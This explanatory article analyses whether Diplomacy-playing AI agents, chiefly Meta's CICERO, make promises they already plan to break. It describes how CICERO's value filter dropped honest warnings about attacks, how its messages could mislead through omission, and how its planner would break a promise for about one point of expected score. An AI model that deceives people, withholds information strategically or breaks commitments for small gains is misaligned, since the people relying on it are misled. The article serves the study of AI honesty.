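# Premeditated deception by AI agents that play Diplomacy

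## What is Diplomacy, and what counts as premeditated deception in it?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game in which seven players negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. The rules don't require players to keep their promises. Allan Calhamer developed the game in the United States in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. AI researchers have built programs to play it for more than twenty years, and in 2022 Meta presented CICERO, an agent that negotiates in ordinary English. There is dispute over whether CICERO and the language models that came after it make promises they already plan to break. The answer depends partly on the rules, which affect how far players can rely on a promise, and partly on what distinguishes a planned betrayal from other broken promises.

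### The rules

The board is a map of Europe in the years before the First World War. Each player runs one great power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and usually goes by its name. Thirty-four of the provinces are supply centres. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the first player to control 18 of them wins, though the surviving players can agree to share a draw. A power may keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each centre it controls, so a player who loses a centre usually has to remove a unit. Each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn, and centres change hands only after the autumn one.

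Each turn of Diplomacy starts with negotiation. In face-to-face games, players get 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 before each later one; online, a single turn can take days. Players may talk in pairs, bargain, threaten, spread rumours or draw up written agreements, but nothing they say or write is binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. All orders take effect at the same time. The only luck is in the draw for countries at the start. Players call the version with free-text messages "full-press Diplomacy".

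### What a promise of support is worth

All units are equally strong, and a tie goes to the defender, so one unit alone cannot push out another that stays put. It needs support from a second unit, which is ordered to give up its own move and add its strength to the first. The second unit may belong to another player.

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. An English army is in Belgium, a German army is in Ruhr, and a French army is in Burgundy, which borders both provinces. If England attacks Ruhr alone, the strengths are equal and neither army moves. If the French army supports the attack, England has a strength of two against one, so it takes Ruhr and the German army has to retreat. England therefore has a reason to ask France for support and offer something in return.

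Suppose that France agrees and then does something else. If the French army only holds, England has wasted a turn and shown Germany its plans. England can lose more if France has a second army in Picardy, which also borders Belgium. France can then order its army in Burgundy into Belgium with support from Picardy. The English army fails to enter Ruhr and is still in Belgium with a strength of one, so the French attack, with a strength of two, dislodges it and England loses a supply centre. If England had distrusted France, it could have ordered the army to hold Belgium with support from a fleet in the North Sea, and the attack would have failed because the strengths were equal. Trusting France ruled out this defence, because a unit ordered to move can receive support only for that move.

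Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, describe a similar loss. France believed that an Italian army in Tyrolia would move to Munich, which was false, and lost first Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. The same paper turns the appeal and the cost of a false offer into three quantities. It borrows from CICERO a value function, meaning an estimate of how well a player will do in future if both sides play given orders. Write *u*(E) for England's estimate and *u*(F) for France's, with England's orders first in each bracket:

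- Bait = *u*(E)[attack, support] − *u*(E)[own plan, support]. This is what England expects to gain by following the proposal if France keeps its word.
- Switch = *u*(E)[attack, support] − *u*(E)[attack, betrayal]. This is what England loses if it follows the proposal and France does not.
- Edge = *u*(F)[attack, betrayal] − *u*(F)[own plan, betrayal]. This is what France gains because England fell for it.

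An offer that scores high on all three is attractive to accept, expensive to be wrong about and profitable to betray.

Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* include lying as part of the game but warn that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies. Players use the word "stab" for an attack on someone who believed the attacker was an ally. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975), the game's inventor, recommends a stab only when it will overwhelm the victim, and never for the sake of a single unit. He also recommends timing it to capture centres in the autumn. A player who follows this advice will often spend at least one round of talks being friendly to someone they are about to attack.

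Calhamer also explains that two neighbours can protect themselves by agreeing on a demilitarized zone (DMZ), made up of one or more provinces that both leave empty. Germany and Russia, for example, might keep out of Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea. Players usually pick provinces without supply centres, because then a surprise move into the zone captures nothing immediately and the other side has time to respond. Such agreements tend to last because a player gains so little by breaking them.

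### Lies, omissions and broken promises

The position around Belgium can illustrate the different things that people call deception. In each case below, France is writing to England.

| Kind | France's message | What is really going on | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: a statement its speaker takes to be false, made so that the listener will believe it | "Germany asked me to help him attack you." | Germany never asked. | The words, and what France knew when writing them |
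| Misleading omission: true words that leave out what the listener most needs to know | "My army in Burgundy won't enter Belgium this turn." | Burgundy will support an attack on Belgium from Picardy. | The words, and the plan France held when writing them |
| Broken commitment: an order promised in a message and absent from the final orders, whatever the reason | "Burgundy will support you into Ruhr." | France writes down the wrong province by mistake. | The words and the final orders |
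| Change of mind: a promise that matched the speaker's plan when made and was dropped when the plan changed | "Burgundy will support you into Ruhr." | France means it, then hears that Italy is coming and sends the army to defend Marseilles. | The words, the final orders, and the plan both before and after the change |
| Premeditated deception: a promise made when the speaker already plans to break it | "Burgundy will support you into Ruhr." | France has already decided to take Belgium. | The words, and the plan France held when writing them |

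Premeditated deception is a lie about one's own future orders. It normally ends in a broken commitment, but so does a change of mind. France can send England the same promise of support in both cases and then not give it. An observer who has only the messages and the final orders cannot tell the two cases apart, because the difference is what France planned when it wrote the message.

The final orders can also hide premeditated deception. A player may promise support without intending to give it, then give it because it turns out to be the best move. The promise was still premeditated deception, even though the player kept it. France also keeps its word if it orders the support it promised England, even if an attack from a third province on the supporting unit cancels that support.

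Silence after a change of mind is harder to classify. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) gives the example of Germany agreeing with England to move to Sweden, then moving to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. The paper counts this as deception even if Germany meant no harm, because England may still act on the old agreement. That definition is reasonable for studying the effect on England, but too broad for deciding whether Germany planned a betrayal. If Germany notices that England is relying on the promise and keeps quiet for that reason, the silence is a misleading omission, but the original promise was still sincere. The paper also notes that a player who claims to have mistyped an order may be telling the truth or lying to cover a betrayal.

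Some human players make promises before they have a plan. Calhamer describes people who agree with everyone before the first move, even when the agreements conflict, and choose which ones to keep while writing their orders. Such a player knows that he will break some promise but not which one, so no single promise is a clear case of premeditated deception. The promises are still deceptive as a group, because each partner wrongly believes that the player is committed to their agreement.

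### How people behave

Human players are the natural baseline for judging how often an AI player does these things and whether its messages reveal it. Niculae and colleagues used players' orders to identify friendships and betrayals in 249 games, with 145,000 messages, from two online platforms. A friendship had to include at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support and span at least three seasons (turns). A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion, and the betrayer was the player who committed the first of these. The researchers matched each betrayal with a friendship that never broke, similar in length and in how far the game had gone, and compared only messages from before the last friendly act.

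In one exchange in their data, Germany proposed a joint campaign and Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through." Austria invaded German territory immediately afterwards. Austria's tone was fairly typical, as eventual betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players whose friendships lasted. Victims used more words about future plans than their betrayers did. Shortly before the betrayal, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more polite.

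These signals are real but weak. A classifier that used them to tell whether a season came from a friendship that would end in betrayal or one that would last was right 57% of the time, against 52% for chance. Almost by definition, the victims had missed the signs, since the study counted only people who were still helping their betrayer. Friendships were also fragile in general. Niculae and colleagues found that a friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, which fell to 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more.

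The study could not determine when the betrayer decided to attack. A season in these games lasted nine days on average, long enough for a sincere ally to reconsider. The researchers offer two possible explanations for the shifts in politeness. A betrayer who has already planned the attack may use politeness as cover, which would be premeditated deception. Alternatively, a partner's rude demands may make the alliance less valuable and prompt the attack, which would be a change of mind.

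*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) got closer to what speakers planned by asking them. In twelve games between humans, players labelled each message they sent as truthful or a lie, and each message they received as one they believed or didn't. The researchers told them that a lie typically means saying something one knows is false in an attempt to deceive the listener. Because senders labelled their own messages, the labels distinguish a false promise from a sincere one that the sender later broke. However, the labels depend on players being candid with the researchers, and they miss omissions that a player doesn't regard as lies.

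Players marked 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies, or about 70 per game and roughly ten per player in each game. In one lie, Russia told Turkey that it would move an army from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support there. Turkey replied truthfully that it didn't mind.

It is less certain how many of the lies were false promises. In 2025 Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the lies by keyword and found 286 that contained words such as "support", "move" or "convoy", 28 that feigned trust or loyalty, 27 false excuses and 24 cases of withheld information. More than half, 459, fitted none of these groups. Sorting by keyword doesn't separate a false promise about one's own army from a lie about someone else's, so 286 is only a rough count of lies about moves. Those 286 lies make up under 1.7% of all messages.

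Lies are also hard for an outside observer to detect. On a sample of 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, the language-based model from the 2020 study found 17% of the lies, and about three in four of the messages it flagged were not lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues did better with a classifier that used bait, switch and edge as well as the text of the message. Of the messages it flagged, 95% were lies, but it found only 24% of the lies in the sample. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal about orders that it could evaluate.

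The human baseline for lying is therefore about one message in twenty. This is not the rate at which people break promises, because it excludes sincere promises that players later dropped. Many messages also contain no promise, so the share of *promises* that are false could be much higher. A comparison with an AI agent has to use the same measure for both.

Researchers began using Diplomacy to test AI because players can talk about anything, while the board is small and precisely defined, so an observer can check what players say against the orders they give. Early programs such as Albert and DipBlue negotiated in a restricted formal language. CICERO, a later program, negotiates in unrestricted English, and Wongkamjan and colleagues note that it generates its messages from a set of planned moves that researchers can log. Researchers had to ask human players what moves they planned.

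## How did CICERO tie its messages to its plans?

CICERO's two main parts are a planner, which picks its orders, and a language model, which writes its messages. The planner gives the language model what Meta's researchers called an intent, a set of planned orders for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. The language model then writes a message to fit the intent. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of CICERO playing France with a plan in which England supports it into Burgundy. The resulting message might be "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

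If this connection had worked perfectly, CICERO could never have promised one order while planning another, and it could have broken a promise only by changing its plan afterwards. In practice, the connection was good but imperfect, and it covered only part of what CICERO wrote.

### Learning to write from human games

The researchers started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which had already been trained on text from the internet. They trained it further on games that people had played online at webDiplomacy.net. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, report that the site supplied 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, with almost 13 million messages in total.

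The model predicted the next message from one player to another. Its input was the sender's conversations with all six other players, the position on the board, recent orders and some details such as the sender's skill rating. In play, the researchers always set the rating to the top level so that CICERO would imitate better players. This input served to ground messages, which means making them depend on, and agree with, the board, the conversation and the agent's planned orders.

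The first two are in the record of any game, but planned orders are not. A model trained without them would write like a human player, lies included, and its messages would have no connection to the orders CICERO was about to give. The researchers therefore wanted to train the model on each human message together with the plan behind it, so that during play they could give it CICERO's own plan. But the webDiplomacy records contain only players' messages and final orders, so the researchers had to guess the plans.

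### Guessing what human players meant

Bakhtin and colleagues rejected using a player's final orders as the label for the plan behind a message, because the player may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message. In the Belgium example, France falsely promises England that "Burgundy will support you into Ruhr" and then attacks Belgium. Labeling that message with France's final orders would pair an offer of support with a plan to attack Belgium. A language model trained on enough pairs like this would learn to offer support to players it is about to attack.

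The researchers trained a second model, the intent model, to read a conversation and predict what orders the two players would give. They wanted it to predict orders that matched what the players had said, even if the players' actual orders didn't. As one step toward this, they trained it only on turns where the players seemed to have told the truth.

The players in *It Takes Two to Lie* marked their own messages as true or false, but nobody had done this for the webDiplomacy messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they used a dialogue model to detect likely lies instead. For each turn, the model estimated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The researchers then removed the 5% of turns where a complaint was most likely.

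This is a crude test. People complain about a broken promise whether or not the other player planned to break it, so the score can't separate premeditated deception from a change of mind. That matters little for labelling, because in both cases the final orders don't match the words. A bigger problem is that a lie nobody would notice gets a low score. The 5% cut may also have been too small. Those players lied in about 5% of their messages, but a turn usually contains several messages, so probably more than 5% of turns contained a lie. Some lies presumably stayed in the "truthful" subset.

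The researchers then used the intent model to label every message in the dialogue games. They gave the model the conversation only up to the message being labeled, so that later changes of plan couldn't affect the label. They also added invented messages from both players saying "I've entered those orders", which pushed the model to predict that both would do what they had just discussed. To predict the listener's orders, they gave the model only the messages between the two players, as if the listener were coordinating with nobody else.

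France's false promise should now get a different label, "Burgundy supports the attack on Ruhr." The language model learns to write that promise when the plan is to keep it.

To check the labels, the researchers marked 194 messages by hand with the orders they referred to. For example, they marked "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" with the order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. The basic intent model's predictions contained the right orders 77% of the time. This rose to 87% when the researchers started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue, to 93% with the invented lines of agreement, and to 97% with the truthful subset. So the lie detector added the last four points, or about eight messages in this test.

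Brown and colleagues used the lie detector's truthful subset only for the intent model. The language model that wrote CICERO's messages still trained on the human lies, each labeled as if it were sincere. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* is therefore misleading when it describes CICERO's creators as having removed its ability to lie.

This works for lies about the speaker's own orders, because an intent contains those orders, but it does much less for other lies. For example, nothing in an intent could make "Germany asked me to help him attack you" true or false, because an intent holds orders for only the speaker and the listener. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that would include third parties' orders, but decided against them because they are harder to infer from human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

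### What went into an intent during play

In a real game, the planner replaced the intent model. CICERO's half of the intent was the orders it would play if the turn ended at that moment, and the planner recomputed them each time CICERO sent or received a message. Brown and colleagues had CICERO commit to a single set of orders to avoid inconsistency between its messages and its actions.

The listener's half was partly a prediction and partly a wish. The researchers first narrowed down the listener's possible orders to those that passed two tests:

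- The planner considered them likely, either because they were good for the listener or because the conversation pointed towards them.
- A model of human conversation considered them a likely thing to discuss at that point.

To count as "likely", orders had to be only a tenth as probable as the most probable option. Of the orders that passed both tests, CICERO used the ones that were best for itself, assuming that it played its own planned orders. If none passed both, it used the orders that a human would most probably talk about.

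Suppose CICERO is England and plans to attack Ruhr from Belgium. The French army in Burgundy will probably hold, but it might support the attack. As long as support is at least a tenth as likely as holding, and is natural to bring up, CICERO will ask France for it, which is an ordinary, honest request.

Suppose CICERO is France and plans to take Belgium from England. By the same rule, it should look for the English orders that leave Belgium most exposed, such as an attack on Ruhr. CICERO could then write "I think you should go for Ruhr", which would fit both halves of its intent. The message would recommend the move that lets CICERO's attack succeed, without saying anything false about CICERO's own orders. This example is hypothetical, but nothing in the selection rule prevents such advice.

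CICERO's promises about later turns were less closely tied to its planning. An intent also included orders for future turns, up to the next one with movement, but a model that imitated humans, rather than the planner, chose these based on the plan for the current turn. Brown and colleagues reasoned that planning them wasn't worth the computing time because the future was too uncertain. So when CICERO offered help for next year, the offer reflected what people tend to talk about in such positions, and the planner hadn't calculated whether giving that help would benefit CICERO.

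The speed of the games also slightly weakened the link between CICERO's messages and its plans. Negotiation turns in its league lasted five minutes, and the researchers ran each of its conversations on a separate machine. While CICERO was preparing a reply to a player, only a new message from that player could interrupt it. A message to England could therefore be based on a plan that didn't yet reflect what Germany had just written.

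### How well the messages fitted the plans

Two expert Diplomacy players, both members of the research team, picked 126 positions from human games that they found interesting. They then rated messages from three versions of the language model without knowing which version had written which message. These are the shares of messages that passed, before any filtering:

| What the model was given | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
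|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| Conversation and board | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

The first model was consistent with the plan 76% of the time even though it had no access to the plan, probably because many messages contain too little about moves to contradict anything. The number of contradictions is a fairer measure, and intents cut it from 30 in 126 messages to 9.

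A message can be consistent with CICERO's plan and still mislead. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of intents by giving CICERO three different plans for the same position, in which it plays England. In one plan, England lands an army in Norway and also moves into the Barents Sea against Russia. CICERO tells Germany about both moves but mentions only Norway to Russia: "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" In another plan, England lands in Norway and helps France into Belgium, and the message to Russia is word for word the same. The paper correctly describes all of these messages as consistent with the plans. But Russia cannot tell from its message whether an attack is coming, and in the first case the message misleads by leaving out the move into the Barents Sea.

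Bakhtin and colleagues write that hostile plans also sometimes fell outside the language model's training data, because people seldom announce their attacks honestly. The labelling method probably added to this problem. When a human covered an attack with a friendly promise, the label was friendly too, so the training data paired few hostile plans with messages to the intended victim. The model therefore had the least training for the situations where a player has most reason to lie. The figure for those situations may be lower than the overall 92.86%.

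There is less evidence that intents helped CICERO win. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, called intents critical to the research but said it had never tried a version without them against people. It expected such a version to frustrate players and to be quickly recognised as an AI. In simulated games against six bots that imitated human players, CICERO did slightly better without intents and filters, taking 35.5% of the score compared with 32.0% with them. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the bots, which became friendlier the more messages they got, whatever the messages said, and CICERO could send more without filters. This is plausible, since talking more had almost no effect when the opponents were copies of CICERO. Even so, the main evidence for intents is still the expert ratings, which measure consistency and quality,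 not playing strength.

### Filtering out nonsense and contradictions

CICERO sent about 130 messages per game, so even a small error rate would have been noticeable. The researchers therefore had it write several drafts of each message and put them through a series of filters.

The largest filter screened for nonsense. The researchers took real human messages and damaged them, for example by changing "Move to Paris this turn" to "Move to Picardy this turn", or by blanking out half the words and having a weaker model fill the gaps. They trained 16 classifiers to tell the damaged messages from the real ones, and CICERO discarded a draft if any classifier scored it as likely enough to be damaged. On 362 messages that experts had annotated, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense.

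The filter also removed many good messages. Experts had labelled 24% of the messages in its tuning data as nonsense, but the filter removed 63%, so about two in three of the messages it removed were fine. In the league games, it blocked 53% of drafts. A simpler filter blocked around 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the language model tended to invent details about a personal life with nothing to base them on.

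A separate filter checked for drafts that contradicted the intent. It used a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. The model estimated how likely CICERO's planned orders were without the draft, and then how likely they would be if CICERO had sent it. If the draft made the planned orders noticeably less likely, CICERO discarded it. For example, if France plans to move from Burgundy to Belgium, the draft "Burgundy will support you into Ruhr" should make the model rate that move as much less likely, and CICERO should discard the draft.

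The researchers tested the filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of CICERO, including 20 that experts had marked as contradicting the intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%), but it also removed 24% of the other messages, or about 18 for every contradiction it caught. In the league games, it removed 19% of drafts.

A Diplomacy expert also reviewed the filter's decisions in five games that CICERO played against itself. Most of the blocked messages weren't clear contradictions, though many were poor or, in the expert's words, "generic waffle". The expert found no case where a blocked contradiction would have helped CICERO. The sample is small, but it suggests that the contradictions were mostly mistakes by the language model rather than useful lies.

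The filter checked drafts only against CICERO's own orders for the current turn, so it was not designed to catch false claims about other players or about next year. It also didn't compare drafts with CICERO's earlier promises. Meta published an exchange from a test game in which CICERO, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later wrote that it wasn't a fan of the move. If the plan changes between two messages, they can contradict each other even though each matched the plan when it was written. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that consistency this short-lived hardly counts as consistency.

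### How many contradictions got through?

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but they don't give a rate. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. In the expert ratings, 9 of 126 drafts (7.1%) were inconsistent with the plan. If the filter catches 65% of these, 35% survive. The filter also removes about 24% of all drafts, so the survivors are a share of the remaining 76%:

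(7.1% × 35%) ÷ 76% ≈ 3.3%

So about 3% of the messages CICERO sent may have contradicted its plan at the time.

This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because its figures come from different test sets. The experts chose the 126 positions because they were interesting, which may have made contradictions more common. Only 2% of the 1,013 messages used to test the filter were contradictions, and starting from that figure gives an estimate of about 1%. But those messages came from an early version of CICERO, and the 20 contradictions among them are too few to measure the filter's performance precisely. The nonsense filter may have lowered the rate further, since 12 of its 16 classifiers also had access to the intent.

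CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. If 1% to 3% of them contradicted its plans, that would be about one to four contradictions per game. Not all of these would be promises, but a false promise would look just like premeditated deception to someone who could see both the plan and the message, even if the language model made it by mistake. The estimate isn't comparable with the human rate of lying, because the human rate includes lies that an intent doesn't cover.

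### Why the value filter favoured silence about attacks

If a language model's messages faithfully follow a hostile plan, they may reveal that plan to the victim. Bakhtin and colleagues call this "information leakage", and they built one more filter to reduce it.

CICERO wrote eight drafts of a message. For each one, the planner predicted how the listener would play after reading it, then estimated CICERO's score if it played its planned orders. If the best draft's expected score was at least 0.007 higher than the worst's, or at least 1.1 times as high, CICERO dropped the bottom three drafts and chose at random from the rest. An average player scores 0.143. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

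The Belgium example shows what this does to a hostile plan. CICERO is France and plans to take Belgium, which England can still defend. Suppose that CICERO's expected score is 0.18 if the attack works and 0.14 if it fails, and that England's response depends on the message as follows (all of these numbers are invented):

| Draft | Chance that England defends | CICERO's expected score |
|---|---|---|
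| "I'm going to take Belgium this turn." | 60% | 0.156 |
| "Do you have any plans for Norway?" | 20% | 0.172 |
| "Burgundy will support you into Ruhr." | 5% | 0.178 |

The gap between the first draft and the last is 0.022, so the filter would apply, and the honest warning would be among the first drafts it removed. It would keep the question about Norway because that question reveals nothing.

The lie gets the highest score because the value filter has no term for honesty. However, the language model is unlikely to write the lie when given this intent, and the contradiction filter will probably catch it if it does. If the lie gets past both, the value filter will let it through. CICERO then picks at random from the remaining drafts, so the lie is no more likely to be chosen than the question about Norway. The value filter therefore penalised honesty about an attack but did not favour lying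 over changing the subject.

Brown and colleagues defend this by comparing it to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who plans to play rock shouldn't honestly announce it. Human experts mildly agreed with the filter's choices. When they had a preference between a message it had kept and one it had dropped, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

CICERO could also avoid revealing an attack by not writing at all. A separate model decided whether to message each player, based on what humans had done in similar situations and without access to the intent. The researchers worried that CICERO would write too little, so they made it try to message everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game years. They also made it try to message a player whenever its initial plan had the two of them supporting or convoying each other, or attacking the same opponent. They added no such rule for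 plans to attack the player concerned, so after the first two years, those plans didn't prompt CICERO to write.

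## How did CICERO choose its plans, and how easily could it drop a promise?

CICERO's planner chose orders based on the score it expected from them and how likely a person would be to give them after the same conversation. A promise affected the choice mainly through that likelihood, which had a small weight. With plausible numbers, CICERO would break a promise to gain about one point, on a scale where a win is worth 100 points and an average player gets 14.

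### Why self-play was not enough

Programs for chess, Go and poker became superhuman through self-play, playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. This guarantee doesn't hold in seven-player Diplomacy, because a player needs allies who cooperate in the same way it does.

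Suppose England has an army in Belgium, France has one in Burgundy, and both want to drive the German army out of Ruhr. Either can attack with the other's support, but if both attack or both order support, the German army stays where it is. Programs that train together can settle on either country as the attacker, and a program that has learned one convention will fail with partners who use the other.

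Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, found this kind of failure in DORA, an agent that learned the game without messages ("no-press" Diplomacy) purely by self-play. In a two-player version, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, it played well only with partners that shared its conventions. One DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an older agent that had learned from human games, when an equal share would be 14.3%. One SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Two DORAs trained from different random starting points couldn't cooperate either, and each scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other.

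### What the anchor policy adds

An agent can instead imitate people, using a model trained on human games to predict what a person would do in its position and then doing the same. Such an agent fits in with human habits but tends to play badly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that imitation models in chess and Go are weaker than the strong players they learn from. In Diplomacy, an agent that only imitated people scored 4.5% against six copies of CICERO.

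Another player's messages could also lead a pure imitator to keep a promise it had never made. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which the imitation model, playing England, assigned a 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now assigned an 85% probability to convoying the army to Belgium. According to the researchers, people usually write such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treated the message as a sign of one.

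CICERO's designers combined the two approaches. The planner searched for orders with a high expected score, but its objective included a penalty for moving away from the imitation model's predictions. In this role the imitation model is called the anchor policy.

This combination had already worked in Diplomacy without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament in which several agents played with 62 people. Two versions of Diplodocus, which used an anchor policy in both training and play, had average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is clear.

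### How piKL works

CICERO's planning method, piKL, takes the last two letters of its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. piKL treats each turn as a small game of its own. It assumes that every player chooses a policy π that maximises a modified utility:

U(π) = u(π, π₋) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The symbols mean the following:

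- π is the player's policy, which gives a probability to each possible action *a*. An action is a complete set of orders for all the player's units.
- π₋ stands for the policies of all the other players.
- u(π, π₋) is the player's expected final score if everyone follows these policies. A value function, which CICERO's designers trained through self-play, supplies the estimates.
- τ is the player's anchor policy.
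- KL(π ‖ τ) is the sum, over all actions, of π(*a*) · ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose.
- λ is the anchor strength, which sets how much expected score a player will give up to stay close to the anchor policy.

What is best for one player depends on what the others do, so piKL reaches its answer in rounds. In round *t*, it first works out Q(*a*), the score that action *a* would earn against the other players' policies as they stood after the previous round. It then computes a new policy:

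π_new(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means that piKL rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Finally, it averages the new policy with the earlier ones:

π_t = ((t − 1) / t) · π_(t−1) + (1 / t) · π_new

Jacob and colleagues proved that the method converges to an equilibrium, in which no player can raise their modified utility by changing their policy if the other players keep theirs.

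In the second formula, if one action is worth λ more than another, piKL multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by *e*, or about 2.7, compared with the anchor policy. When λ is large, even a valuable action gets only a small boost, so the prediction stays close to what people usually do. As λ shrinks, slighter advantages are enough to move the prediction away from usual human play.

CICERO measured value as the expected final score in the game, from 0 to 1. These numbers are easier to read on a scale of 0 to 100, where 0.01 becomes one point.

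### How CICERO discounted other players' promises

Messages influenced the planner through the anchor policy. The imitation model's input included CICERO's conversations as well as the board and recent orders, so a new message could change its predictions, which piKL then used as its starting point.

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays France and proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees and asks the French fleet to go back to the North Atlantic, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw from the English Channel. It moves its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack. It attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies in place. In a third case, England offers to withdraw only if France also moves its armies out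 of Kiel and Holland. CICERO's planner rejects this because it would leave France too exposed. CICERO moves the fleet back but keeps the armies on the coast.

CICERO decided how far to rely on another player's promise with a planning algorithm called piKL, which combined what people usually do after sending a similar message with what the sender would gain by doing something else. The more the sender stood to gain by breaking the promise, the less CICERO relied on it. CICERO did not classify any message as true or false, and the lie detector that its designers used to prepare training data had no role during play.

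CICERO also allowed for differences between players. In a variant called DiL-piKL, each player draws a new λ in every round from a range of values. Bakhtin and colleagues interpret these values in the Diplodocus paper as different types of player. A type with a high λ follows human convention closely, while a type with a low λ mostly pursues its score. CICERO used six equally likely values from 0.001 to 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

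Suppose another player, France, has promised to support England, and the anchor policy gives France a 90% chance of doing so and a 10% chance of attacking England instead. The table applies the piKL formula to these invented figures. It holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and ignores an adjustment that raised λ in positions where the final score was hard to predict.

| Value to France of attacking instead of supporting | Predicted attack, λ = 0.3 | Predicted attack, λ = 0.03 | Predicted attack, λ = 0.001 | Average over CICERO's six values |
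|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points less | 9% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| The same | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 point more | 10% | 13% | 100% | 39% |
| 3 points more | 11% | 23% | 100% | 53% |

A promise that France has no reason to break stays believable, but if breaking the same promise would gain France three points, CICERO would predict about a 50% chance of an attack.

Players' private messages complicated these predictions. If CICERO agrees with Austria on an attack, it shouldn't predict that France will respond to the agreement, because France hasn't seen the messages. CICERO therefore ran a separate calculation for each of the other six players, based only on its own conversation with that player. In each calculation, it used a faster model for the remaining five players, which took in the board but no messages. Meta AI explains that each calculation also covered what the other player would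 expect CICERO to do.

### The price of breaking a promise

Once CICERO had predicted the others' orders, it chose its own. It first combined the six predictions by sampling 1,000 sets of orders for the other players. It gave more weight to combinations that looked like the result of private deals it couldn't see. It then picked the action with the highest value of

u(*a*) + λ · ln τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003

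Here u(*a*) is CICERO's expected score if it plays action *a* against the predicted orders, and τ(*a*) is the probability that the anchor policy gives to *a* after the conversation so far. The logarithm is zero or negative, so the second term is a penalty that grows as a human becomes less likely to choose the action.

Suppose that CICERO is France and has promised to support England's attack on Ruhr. Its alternative is to stab England by taking Belgium. After the conversation, the anchor policy gives the promised orders a probability of 0.6 and the stab a probability of 0.01. The difference between the two penalties is

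0.003 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.01) = 0.003 × ln 60 ≈ 0.012

CICERO keeps its promise unless the stab is worth at least about 1.2 points more than the promised orders.

A gain of 1.2 points is small. CICERO's league games ended after the in-game year 1908 at the latest, and if nobody had won outright, the players split 100 points in proportion to the squares of their supply centre counts. Suppose the final counts are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 0, and CICERO has the 5. It scores 25/206 of the total, or 12.1 points. With one more centre, taken from the leader, it would score 36/202, or 17.8 points. The extra centre is worth 5.7 points, so a stab that raised CICERO's chance of ending with it by about 21 percentage points would gain enough to outweigh the broken promise, provided CICERO lost nothing elsewhere as a result.

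The gain required for CICERO to stab also rises slowly as the stab becomes less likely under the anchor policy, because the penalty depends on a logarithm. If the anchor policy gave the stab a probability of 1 in 10,000, CICERO would still play it for a gain of 2.6 points.

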